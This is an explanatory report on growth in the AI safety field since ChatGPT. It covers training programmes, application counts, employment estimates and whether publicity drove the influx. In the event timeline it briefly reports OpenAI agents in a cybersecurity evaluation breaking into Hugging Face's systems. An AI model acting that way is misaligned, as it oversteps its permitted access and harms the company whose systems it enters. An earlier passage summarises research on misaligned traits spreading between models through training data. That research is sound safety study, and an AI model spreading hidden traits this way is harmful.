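# Newcomers to AI safety since ChatGPT: how many came, by what routes, and who they are

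## AI safety, its training programmes and the years since ChatGPT

AI safety is research, policy work and related activity that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Most of it concerns general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT, which can write text, answer technical questions and produce working code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks from such systems into three groups: malicious use, such as using a model to mount a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon; malfunctions, in which a model gives unreliable answers or, in the extreme case, escapes human control; and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition leaves these out, which brings it closer to what people in the field usually mean by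 "AI safety".

Many of those people worry most about loss of control. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has long steered people into the field. Its guide *AI safety technical research* attributes the worst risks to "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their makers do not want. The technical task of preventing this is called the alignment problem.

### What the work is and who employs people to do it

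Technical work ranges from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on current models to find out what might go wrong and how to prevent it, and they spend much of their time programming. In one experiment, research fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a model that favoured owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to favour owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the data was carefully filtered, but only when both models derived from the same base model. The result is useful to any developer who trains new models on the output of older ones.

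Theorists try to work out mathematically what properties a safe system would need and how to check for them. There are fewer of these jobs. Outside technical research, people draft regulation, advise governments, forecast how AI will develop or study how one country could verify that another is keeping to an agreement.

Four sorts of employer hire for this work.

- **AI companies.** Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the most capable models and also employ teams to make them safe. 80,000 Hours warns that a job at such a company carries some risk of doing harm, because the same company is pushing the technology forward.
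- **Non-profits.** METR tests whether leading models could pose catastrophic risks, Redwood Research works on ways to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, and the Alignment Research Center does theory.
- **Universities.** Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell a group at MIT.
- **Government institutes.** Britain and the United States each set one up around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, tests leading models before their release and has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, having started life in the science department.

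The field has no clear boundary. Much relevant academic research isn't labelled as safety work, as 80,000 Hours points out, and some engineering jobs on safety teams require little knowledge of AI safety. Anyone counting the field has to decide whether to include these researchers and engineers. The field is small on any count. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, estimates that it has a few thousand people.

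### From a first course to a job

Few universities offer degrees in AI safety, so newcomers mostly learn it through short programmes outside universities. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the order in which people who want a technical research job usually take these programmes.

Training begins with an introductory course. The team that had run the AGI Safety Fundamentals series founded BlueDot Impact to concentrate on courses. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) Most BlueDot students now start with a course on AGI strategy and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Each course is free and online and takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Complete beginners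 can take a 90-minute version. BlueDot also gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field, and to journalists, writers and video-makers who explain the risks to the public, whose work may bring in more newcomers.

The next step after the course is practical training. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. Its ninth round started in London on 5 October 2026. The teaching material is online, and the *Roadmap* post recommends that people who do not get a place work through it in a study group, because many mentors in later programmes assume that applicants know it. Shorter options include a three-day hackathon from Apart Research and ML4Good, a week-long bootcamp.

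Then the newcomer needs research to show. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with experienced mentors for three-month projects, which are part-time and remote so that participants can keep a job or continue a degree. The older AI Safety Camp does something similar. Participants hope to get a paper into a good conference. They often fail the first time, and the *Roadmap* post tells readers to expect several part-time projects in a row.

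The full-time fellowships are much harder to get into. The best-known is MATS. According to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project under a mentor, with a stipend, housing and money for computing. They can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and more than 80% of them get it, so the fellowship often lasts most of a year. In 2026 MATS added a ten-week autumn cohort to its summer and winter ones, so its annual totals before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Among the AI companies, Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship, and OpenAI announced one in April 2026.

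Admission to MATS takes about two months and has several stages. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked all applicants for a general application with written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed in the empirical track, the largest technical one, went on to standardised assessments of research taste and programming, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who pass these assessments then apply to particular mentors, who interview and rank them, and a matching procedure combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own. The acceptance rate (the share of applicants who receive an offer) will therefore be far lower if it counts everyone who submitted a general application than if it counts only the people mentors considered.

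There are also more applications than applicants. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have tried many times. People often apply to several SPAR projects at once. Someone who closely follows the *Roadmap* post could be counted by four or five programmes within two years, so adding up applications across programmes would greatly overstate the number of people applying.

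The last step for a newcomer is finding a job. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find what it calls impactful roles within six months of finishing a course. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety full-time. These self-reported figures describe very different groups. MATS fellows have already passed a very selective admissions process and might well have found such jobs without the fellowship.

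Many people skip steps. The *Roadmap* post advises anyone who already has both research and engineering experience, such as a machine-learning researcher with several publications, to apply only to the top fellowships or straight for jobs. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in under a year. It also passes on two rough tests from employers, neither of which involves a course. Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, and a hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview someone who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, offers open problems that readers can start on immediately and names MATS and SPAR as places to find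 a mentor for a first project.

The people MATS features on its website entered AI safety by quite different paths. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, did a SPAR project as well as MATS and is now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Marius Hobbhahn, who did a PhD in machine learning, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and went on to run the research organisation Apollo Research. Cody Rushing was an undergraduate. MATS picked these examples to attract applicants, so they cannot show how common each path is.

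The programmes require few formal credentials, though most successful applicants may have them anyway. Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and MATS welcomes technical researchers without a machine-learning background. The *Roadmap* post reports that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship has at least one first-author paper at a top conference, or something equivalent, though its author admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

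The path into policy work is less uniform than the one into technical research described above. For policy work, MATS looks for people with experience in national security, US–China relations or nuclear policy, who have usually had a career already.

### Effective altruism, the rationalists and LessWrong

Two overlapping communities supplied many of the field's early members and still shape its institutions.

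Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students in Oxford. Its early members argued mostly about which charities save the most lives per pound, but over the following decade many came to see AI as one of the most important problems to work on. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a career, grew out of this movement. The organisation's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also has roots in EA and makes grants to individuals who want to change career into AI safety.

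The rationalist community formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who in 2000 co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its members try to reason more accurately, with particular attention to probability and common errors of judgement. Many of them concluded early on that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Their main forum is LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and many also read Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander.

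Three texts come up again and again when older members of the field explain how they got into it.

- **The "Sequences"** are several hundred essays that Yudkowsky wrote mainly between 2006 and 2009, on reasoning, science, ethics and AI.
- ***Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*** is a very long novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Its Harry has had a scientific education and applies it to magic. AI hardly figures in the story, and readers came to the subject afterwards through the author's other work.
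- ***Superintelligence*** (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, put the case for AI risk in the form of an academic book and reached readers who had never heard of LessWrong.

The communities have remained visible as the field has grown. In 2026 MATS and SPAR still posted their calls for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, and ARENA posted its own on LessWrong. Someone who first hears of AI risk on the news may well find one of these forums later, when looking for a programme to apply to.

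### The public events

People who write about the influx attribute it to a handful of moments when AI risk reached a wide public:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to use.
- **22 March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
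- **1 May 2023:** *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning of the technology's dangers.
- **30 May 2023:** the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war; hundreds of professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed it.
- **3 April 2025:** the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years in which one of two endings is human extinction.
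- **16 September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.
- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

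The 2026 events are too recent to explain much of the rise. MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on 7 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and for its winter cohort on 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay.

The two remaining questions are how many people came and by what route. An *applicant* is anyone who applies to a course, fellowship or job, and an *entrant* is someone who gets a place or is hired. A surge of applicants can leave the number of entrants almost unchanged if the programmes have no more places to give. A person's *first contact* is the source from which they first heard of AI risk or the community around it. Their *entry route* is the whole chain of contacts from there to a programme or job, including any *referral*, meaning a recommendation that led them to apply.

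Rationalist writing and public media are hard to separate in answering that second question, because rationalists helped to write two of the works on the dated list. Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2025 book. Scott Alexander and Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022, both helped to write *AI 2027*. A newcomer whom either work reached through a podcast or a newspaper review still heard the rationalists' argument, even if they had never opened LessWrong.

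## How far applications, places and jobs have grown

Applications to AI safety programmes have grown much faster than places on them or jobs in the field. Between summer 2022 and summer 2025, applications to the MATS research fellowship rose more than twentyfold, while its summer places tripled. The number of people working at AI safety organisations roughly doubled or tripled over the same period, though the only detailed count is rough.

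### Applications to MATS

MATS first let anyone apply in summer 2022, and it accepted 33% of applicants. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows, which implies about 94 applicants. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first form. That cohort had 98 fellows, according to MATS, which implies about 2,280 applicants. Both totals are estimates from rounded percentages and would be slightly higher if some people turned down an offer.

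MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a direct count of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Of these, 1,991 passed a first screening and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. The acceptance rate was 5.7% for all applicants and 16% for those who applied to mentors.

These are best treated as credible working figures. They come from a page that names no author and is not on MATS's own website. The page is one of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) ran, or had someone run, on its internal records to help design admissions for the autumn cohort. The overview is dated 10 May 2026. The write-up has at least one error, giving the share of mentor-stage applicants who were then ranked as about 30%, when 189 out of 804 is 24%. The totals do fit the public record, since MATS's *Summer 2026* announced a cohort of 120.

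| | Summer 2022 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 94 (estimate) | about 2,280 (estimate) | 2,203 |
| Fellows | 31 | 98 | 120 (planned) |
| Mentors | 7 | 57 | 100 (planned) |
| Acceptance rate | 33% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile with MATS's own account of its growth. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, wrote that applications were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year. In January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he gave a lower range of 1.4 to 1.7 and guessed that about 1.5 would hold in future. (The podcast's transcript is machine-made and garbles several names. The Future of Life Institute reposted the episode, without a transcript, as *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?* (2026).) The number of people who applied for summer 2026 was slightly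 below the estimate for the year before, whereas growth by a factor of 1.8 would have brought it to about 4,100, and even 1.4 to about 3,200.

The two summers may not be comparable, mainly because MATS changed its application process. Duplicate records make almost no difference, since MATS found only 24 in the 2025 data and seven in the 2026 data. In 2025 people filled in an intake form and then applied separately to mentors, who each reviewed their own applicants. About 7% of those who completed every stage got in, which implies that only about 1,400 people did so. In 2026 MATS reviewed everyone centrally first, and its opening form asked about background, experience and motivation. If that form put off people who would have started an application in 2025 and then given up, the 2,203 applications in 2026 should be compared with a number somewhere between 1,400 and 2,280. Applications grew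 by 57% measured against 1,400, which is within Kidd's later range, and didn't grow measured against 2,280, so neither comparison supports 1.8.

MATS's move to three cohorts a year will raise the annual number of applications even if interest in each round stays the same. If every round attracts 2,200 applications, going from two rounds to three raises the total from 4,400 to 6,600. This 50% increase happens to match Kidd's guess for future growth. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the dates and research areas of the first autumn cohort, but neither it nor MATS's call for winter 2027 gives an applicant count.

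### Applications to other programmes

The best evidence that growth continued in 2026 comes from SPAR, the part-time research programme. Kairos, which runs it, reported around September 2026 that the latest round had received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. This 150% increase is faster than any growth Kidd claimed for MATS. Kairos had a reason to stress demand, because it published the figure while announcing $50 million in new funding and advertising jobs. But it also volunteered that many more of the applications seemed to be of lower quality, and that the number of strong ones had risen more slowly.

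The application deadlines may explain why MATS looks flat and SPAR does not. MATS closed applications for summer 2026 on 18 January, and SPAR closed its spring round on 14 January. If Kairos's figure of 2,400 refers to that spring round, as the six-month gap suggests, then SPAR's surge came entirely after the last MATS count. The autumn and winter MATS rounds would show whether the surge extended to the full-time fellowships.

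Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he believed applications to BlueDot's introductory courses were growing by about 370% a year. He attributed this to BlueDot's marketing and thought it was far too fast to last. The figure is second-hand and ambiguous, since people use "370% growth" to mean a rise to either 3.7 or 4.7 times the old level.

Kidd also recalled that the Anthropic fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. If the 2% rate held for every cohort, the programme has had roughly 10,000 applications. This is only a rough estimate, because it relies on Kidd's memory of the acceptance rate at a programme he doesn't run.

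Introductory courses are far easier to get into. The organisers of the Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week online programme, report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of AI safety courses, so at least two in five applicants took part. They don't break the figures down by round, so it's unclear whether interest rose.

### Why there are fewer people than applications

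These applications came from a smaller number of people. For summer 2026, for example, MATS applicants could choose as many research areas as they liked. Empirical research had 1,683 applicants, theory 687, policy and strategy 445, technical governance 373 and computing infrastructure 277. These add up to 3,465, which is 57% more than the 2,203 people who applied.

MATS removed this kind of double counting from its overall figure. Kairos's figure of 6,000 for SPAR counts applications, so the number of people who applied could be much lower.

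The same person can also apply in more than one round. Of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 2,077 received no offer. All of them had time to apply again by the June deadline for autumn and the September deadline for winter. MATS makes reapplying easy by letting people who applied earlier in 2026 reuse their answers. Someone who applies to all three rounds is therefore counted three times in the year's total.

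The overlap between programmes' applicants has probably grown too. Kidd notes that there are many more programmes than in the early days, so the average newcomer probably sends more applications now than in 2022. Some of the growth in every series above may therefore come from the same people applying more often. Programmes could measure this by comparing their applicant lists.

### Places

MATS's summer cohorts grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year from 2022 to 2025, and by a further 22% in 2026 if all 120 planned places were filled. Its cumulative totals suggest that it has recently expanded more than the summer cohorts alone show. In January 2026, Kidd counted 446 fellows since the programme began. MATS reported 527 alumni in its call for the autumn cohort and 631 in its August call for the winter one. If all three figures count the same thing, MATS added 185 people in about eight months,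 an increase of two-fifths.

BlueDot, introducing an interview with Kidd, describes MATS as growing "from 15 scholars to 175 fellows". The 175 is probably the total for a whole year rather than a single cohort, since MATS called its 2026 summer cohort of 120 the largest so far.

A shortage of willing mentors doesn't seem to limit places. MATS had more than four fellows for each mentor in summer 2022, 1.7 in summer 2025 and a planned 1.2 in summer 2026. MATS also turns away many would-be mentors. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part. For the cohort that started in January 2026, MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants, compared with 100% in summer 2022. Kidd's estimate of the yearly growth in mentor applications fell from 2.2 times in November 2025 to around 1.5 times in January 2026, which suggests that these estimates are rough.

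SPAR has also expanded, from over 80 projects in one earlier round, which planned to take more than 200 people, to over 130 projects in spring 2026. This growth is modest compared with the rise in applications from 2,400 to 6,000. The Anthropic fellowship has added more than 200 places since early 2025. Smaller programmes add places slowly. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, planned for about 25 fellows in its summer 2026 cohort.

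By far the largest growth in places has been in introductory courses. BlueDot's *About us* gives the following history:

- **2022:** 400 participants in the first AI safety course
- **2023:** 900 people trained
- **2024:** 3,500 people trained
- **By 2026:** more than 10,000 people trained in total

The number of people BlueDot trained almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Growth after that is harder to judge because the total, "more than 10,000", is a minimum and the real figure may be a good deal higher. If it were barely above 10,000, subtracting the first three years would leave about 5,200 people for 2025 and whatever part of 2026 the total covers, which would mean annual intake stopped growing after 2024.

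BlueDot can expand this way because its courses are short and online, whereas each MATS fellow needs about three months of a researcher's supervision. Almost all the places in a combined total would be on short courses.

### People employed

The most detailed count of people working in the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong. It counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on AI safety count as one. In 2022 McAleese estimated about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. In 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500, bringing the total from about 400 to about 1,100.

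McAleese listed the relevant organisations he could find, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and the year each began. He estimated how many people worked on safety at the technical ones from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. He describes the final number for each organisation as "an intuitive guess". Readers corrected some entries, including one organisation he had listed twice.

To estimate the trend over earlier years, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which is a serious flaw. Google DeepMind is listed with 30 technical safety researchers, so the model gives it 30 in every year since it was founded in 2010. Anthropic has 40 in every year from 2021. Only the founding of a new organisation can raise the total, so if a company tripled its safety team in 2024, the model shows no growth. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at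 most 30 people were doing such research then, while the model shows about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

The same model produced the growth rates that people now quote, 21% a year in technical FTEs and roughly 30% in non-technical ones. Kidd's November 2025 figure for growth in researchers working in the field was 1.25 times a year, but in January he attributed a 25% growth rate to McAleese's analysis, so his figure is not an independent check on McAleese's. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower than it was, so 1.25 is probably too low for the organisations on the list. The model would also miss the growth Kidd described to The Cognitive Revolution, where he said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit, was doubling.

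McAleese's two published totals, 400 and then 1,100 three years later, give a faster growth rate of 1.4 times a year. This is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that he had missed. His earlier model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 604. Some of the difference will be growth and some will be better searching. A rate between 1.25 and 1.4 seems about right for these organisations.

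Much of that growth came from new organisations. Those founded in 2023 or later employ about 240 of the roughly 600 technical FTEs, based on adding up the entries in McAleese's list. The largest are the British AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Goodfire (29), a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The list leaves out a lot of people. McAleese counted staff at organisations with a visible safety focus, so he missed academics who work on the same problems under another label and company employees who spend part of their time on safety. Many Chinese groups are also missing, and the non-technical list includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. Some of his counts look low as well. A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 instead of 30, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the center had about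 18 technical FTEs, not 10.

Other counts are too high. The non-technical list counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, whose research covers AI ethics and the humanities as well as catastrophic risk. A member of the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

MATS's figures offer a rough check on the total. Kidd said that 80% of the 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, which would be about 357 people, or more than half of McAleese's figure for technical FTEs. Both figures could be right, because some of these alumni work in policy and Kidd includes independent researchers who live on grants, whom a list of organisations largely misses. The 80% may also be too high, since MATS later applied it only to alumni who had finished before 2025. Still, it would be surprising if one fellowship had supplied half the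 field's technical researchers, which is another reason to think the true number was well above 600.

More recent estimates are higher but much less detailed. BlueDot's *Startup studio*, an undated plan for helping people found new organisations, puts the number working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and argues that it needs to reach 100,000 by 2030. In a 2026 podcast with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, BlueDot gives a figure of "two to three thousand people" working full-time on making AI go well. These figures can't be compared with McAleese's 1,100 for 2025 to measure growth, because "making AI go well" may cover more than AI safety and BlueDot doesn't list whom it counted.

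### Applications per researcher

Kidd's November 2025 rates imply that competition is getting much worse. If applications multiply by 1.8 each year and the number of researchers by 1.25, then after three years there will be 5.8 times as many applications and just under twice as many researchers. The number of applications per researcher will have roughly tripled.

That result depends heavily on both growth rates, because small differences compound over three years. The table shows how applications per researcher change over that period at Kidd's various growth rates for applications, first using his growth rate for the field and then the faster one implied by McAleese's two totals.

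| Yearly growth in applications | Field grows 1.25 times a year | Field grows 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.0 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 times | 1.4 | no change |

The tripling is the most pessimistic entry. It combines an application rate that MATS's summer 2026 round did not match with a field growth rate that is probably too low. Kidd's own later guess of 1.5 gives an increase of between 20% and 70%. But a few more rounds like SPAR's latest would make even the tripling look too low.

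The calculation also covers only applications to a training programme, which are an imperfect stand-in for job applications. Some MATS applicants are undergraduates with years of study left, and experienced engineers may apply directly to employers. Employers can also struggle to hire even when the number of applicants is growing. According to Kidd, hiring managers say they have the money and the need, but most candidates fall short of their standard. He thinks the main obstacle is management. When a team grows quickly, each new person takes up some of a senior researcher's time, so employers look for people who can soon lead others. He believed one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

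A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25% a year adds about 275 jobs, not counting replacements for people who leave. At 40%, it adds 440. MATS's summer 2026 round alone had roughly eight applicants for each new job at the lower growth rate and five at the higher one.

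## Whether ChatGPT and the news caused the growth

ChatGPT and the publicity around it brought a wave of newcomers to LessWrong in early 2023. They are a weaker explanation for the rise in applications, because demand for career advice was growing faster before ChatGPT than after it, and the programmes were expanding and advertising over the same years. Much of the publicity's effect was probably indirect, so its share of the growth is hard to measure.

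The claim that publicity caused the growth depends on three premises:

1. Interest in AI safety rose when coverage rose.
2. Newcomers name the coverage, or ChatGPT itself, as what brought them.
3. No rival explanation accounts for most of the rise.

### Whether interest rose at the right time

The best evidence for the first premise comes from LessWrong's moderators. On 4 April 2023, Raemon announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* because many new users were arriving to discuss AI who had little attachment to the site's standards of argument. Raemon thought this shift had been going on for years but had become "much more extreme in the past few months". Moderators would now approve new users' comments before they appeared. Later that month, another moderator, Ruby, attributed the influx to AI's higher profile in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions*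 (2023), noting that people find LessWrong because it ranks well in search results and many other sites link to it. The team was debating whether the site's numbers would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year.

Neither moderator gave a count of new users, but both were describing what they saw that month, so their accounts are better evidence than an explanation of a graph written years later. Raemon's "past few months" also places the start of the surge before the open letter of 22 March and before a *TIME* article a week later, in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of large-scale AI development. This suggests that ChatGPT, or the general excitement about it, caused the surge more than warnings in the press did. The *TIME* article did bring people to the site, but Raemon mentions it because many of them came there to call its members doomsday cultists, and few of those people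 are likely to have applied for a research fellowship.

In late 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, reported in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that many measures of activity had peaked in 2023 and that the spike was over. It attributed the spike to ChatGPT, the *TIME* article and "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long post by Yudkowsky on why he expected AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky published that post in June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT came out.

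According to *EA EDA looking at Forum trends across 2023*, AI safety became the most frequent topic on the Effective Altruism Forum from March 2023, while the total number of posts and comments fell. That looks more like existing members turning to AI safety than new people arriving.

The figures from 80,000 Hours fit the first premise much less well. Its advisers hold one-to-one calls with people who want a career with more social impact, and the organisation has published yearly application numbers for 2020 to 2024.

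| Year | Applications for advice | Change on previous year | Website visits | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | | 3.5 million | |
| 2021 | 2,193 | +141% | 2.8 million | −18% |
| 2022 | 5,663 | +158% | 4.6 million | +62% |
| 2023 | 7,949 | +40% | 6.0 million | +31% |
| 2024 | 9,444 | +19% | 6.6 million | +10% |

ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so it contributed almost nothing to the sixfold growth in applications over that year and the one before. Applications grew by only two-thirds in the next two years, and the number rose by less in 2023 than in 2022. However, these applicants wanted advice on many kinds of work, because 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus only in early 2025. Slower growth in total applications could therefore hide a rise in interest in AI.

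The timing within 2023 looks even worse for the idea that ChatGPT and the news caused the growth. Bella Forristal, head of marketing at 80,000 Hours, reported that website visits, newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice all dipped in the first half of the year, when the open letter, the *TIME* article and Hinton's resignation made the news. They recovered in the third quarter. One of the likely reasons she gave for the dip was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the scandal put people off the whole movement. Another was that 80,000 Hours had spent very little on marketing in the last quarter of 2022, after an unusually strong few months.

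So the AI news may still have had an effect, but the dip suggests it was too weak to outweigh a scandal and a pause in advertising, at least for an organisation with close ties to effective altruism. Lightcone Infrastructure thought FTX's collapse had hurt LessWrong too, though much less, which may be why the two sites moved in opposite directions.

BlueDot's search traffic also doesn't fit well with the idea that ChatGPT and the news caused the growth. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that the number of people reaching BlueDot's website from Google was very stable until BlueDot improved the site in early 2024. Afterwards, Google displayed links to the site 1,518% more often, and 174% more people clicked on them. Jones gives the stable period as a year in one place and 18 months in another. The longer period would include ChatGPT's release,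 and the shorter one might start just after it, but either should cover the news of spring 2023.

BlueDot's flat search traffic in 2023 is only weak evidence that interest in AI safety was flat, because its website was badly built. After the rebuild, Google displayed the site's links about 16 times as often, but clicks rose less than threefold, so each display was only about a sixth as likely to produce a click. This suggests that the site began to appear in many searches where it hadn't appeared before. People may have been searching for AI safety throughout 2023 without seeing BlueDot. Jones himself warns that by 2024 BlueDot was running more courses and interest in AI safety had risen. In any case, search accounted for only 8% of applications to the March 2024 course. BlueDot's intake more than doubled between 2022 and 2023 while its search traffic stayed flat, so most of the extra students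 must have found it some other way.

The MATS figures can't settle the timing. MATS held only two open application rounds before ChatGPT's release, both in 2022, which is too few to show an earlier trend. Applications kept rising until summer 2025, well after LessWrong's spike had passed. A two-year delay is plausible, since someone who first worried about AI in spring 2023 could easily have taken a course and done a part-time project before applying to MATS in 2025. But if any delay is allowed, almost any rise can be matched to some earlier burst of news.

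### What newcomers give as their reason

BlueDot's application form asked people where they had heard about the course. Jones found that about 51% of applications for the March 2024 round came through recommendations, including those from friends, the effective altruism community, 80,000 Hours and some YouTube channels. He does not list news coverage as a source.

This is weaker evidence against the news as a cause than it looks, because the form asked how people found the *course*. Someone who read about Hinton, became frightened and asked a friend what to do would appear in Jones's figures as a referral. The second premise is about what first made people care, so testing it requires a question about first contact.

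Lightcone Infrastructure quotes John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, on an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity's chances were so poor that it should aim to "die with dignity". Wentworth would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment research over the following year did so mainly because of that post. He bases this on occasional conversations with newcomers, and people who talk to a LessWrong author are more likely than most to have read LessWrong. Still, if he is even partly right, some of the growth that people attribute to ChatGPT began eight months before its release.

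MATS advertised its summer 2023 cohort more broadly than before, with a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. In May 2023 Kidd commented that MATS had expected the average applicant from these sources to be somewhat weaker but had "yet to see a massive influx". Applications were still open and he was discussing only these sources, so the total may well have jumped that summer for other reasons. But his comment does show that a mention to an audience already interested in AI safety did not immediately bring the fellowship a very large number of applicants, even when AI safety was prominent in the news.

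### Rival explanations

The strongest rival is that the programmes themselves grew. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and could launch a course only every four to five months. By the end of the year it could launch one every month with the same number of staff. The faster schedule could have produced the near-quadrupling of its intake in 2024 even if public interest had not changed. The number of people available to lead discussion groups had usually limited the places on its courses, according to Jones, so there was probably some unmet demand to draw on. (BlueDot's counts don't quite agree with each other. It claimed more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses in early 2024, while its yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300. If the first number is right, the jump in 2024 was smaller.)

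This explains the rise in entrants but only part of the rise in applicants, as a rough calculation for MATS shows. Each additional mentor gives people another reason to apply, and MATS went from 7 mentors in summer 2022 to 57 in summer 2025. If the number of applicants per mentor had stayed the same, applications would have risen about eightfold. They rose about 24-fold, so applications per mentor tripled. Some of that tripling must come from MATS becoming better known, since in 2022 it was a new programme with hardly any former fellows to recommend it. Publicity about AI is only one of the possible explanations for the rest.

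Paid marketing matters for the organisations that bought it. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, and Forristal says its website figures depend very heavily on such spending. Growth before ChatGPT also followed marketing. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that time spent on its website rose by 38% in 2022 after it put more money into marketing. BlueDot's LinkedIn adverts for its March 2024 course brought in few people. For the June course, Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, put the cost of one application at about £76 through LinkedIn, £137 through Twitter and £1,575 through Reddit. By then, BlueDot could get noticeably more applications by paying for adverts, whatever was in the news, and Kidd, as noted earlier, attributes BlueDot's recent growth to marketing.

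It is harder to tell whether more money for the field caused the growth, because funding did not rise everywhere. FTX's collapse removed a large donor, and Lightcone Infrastructure said in 2024 that most of its past funders could no longer support it or expected to give less. Stipends presumably help people take three months away from a job, and larger stipends should attract more people. But stipends can't explain the growth of BlueDot's courses, which don't pay participants for their time.

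Remote teaching helps to explain the large numbers on introductory courses, because almost anyone with an internet connection can apply to a free online course such as BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. But it can't explain the rise at MATS, whose fellows have to work in person.

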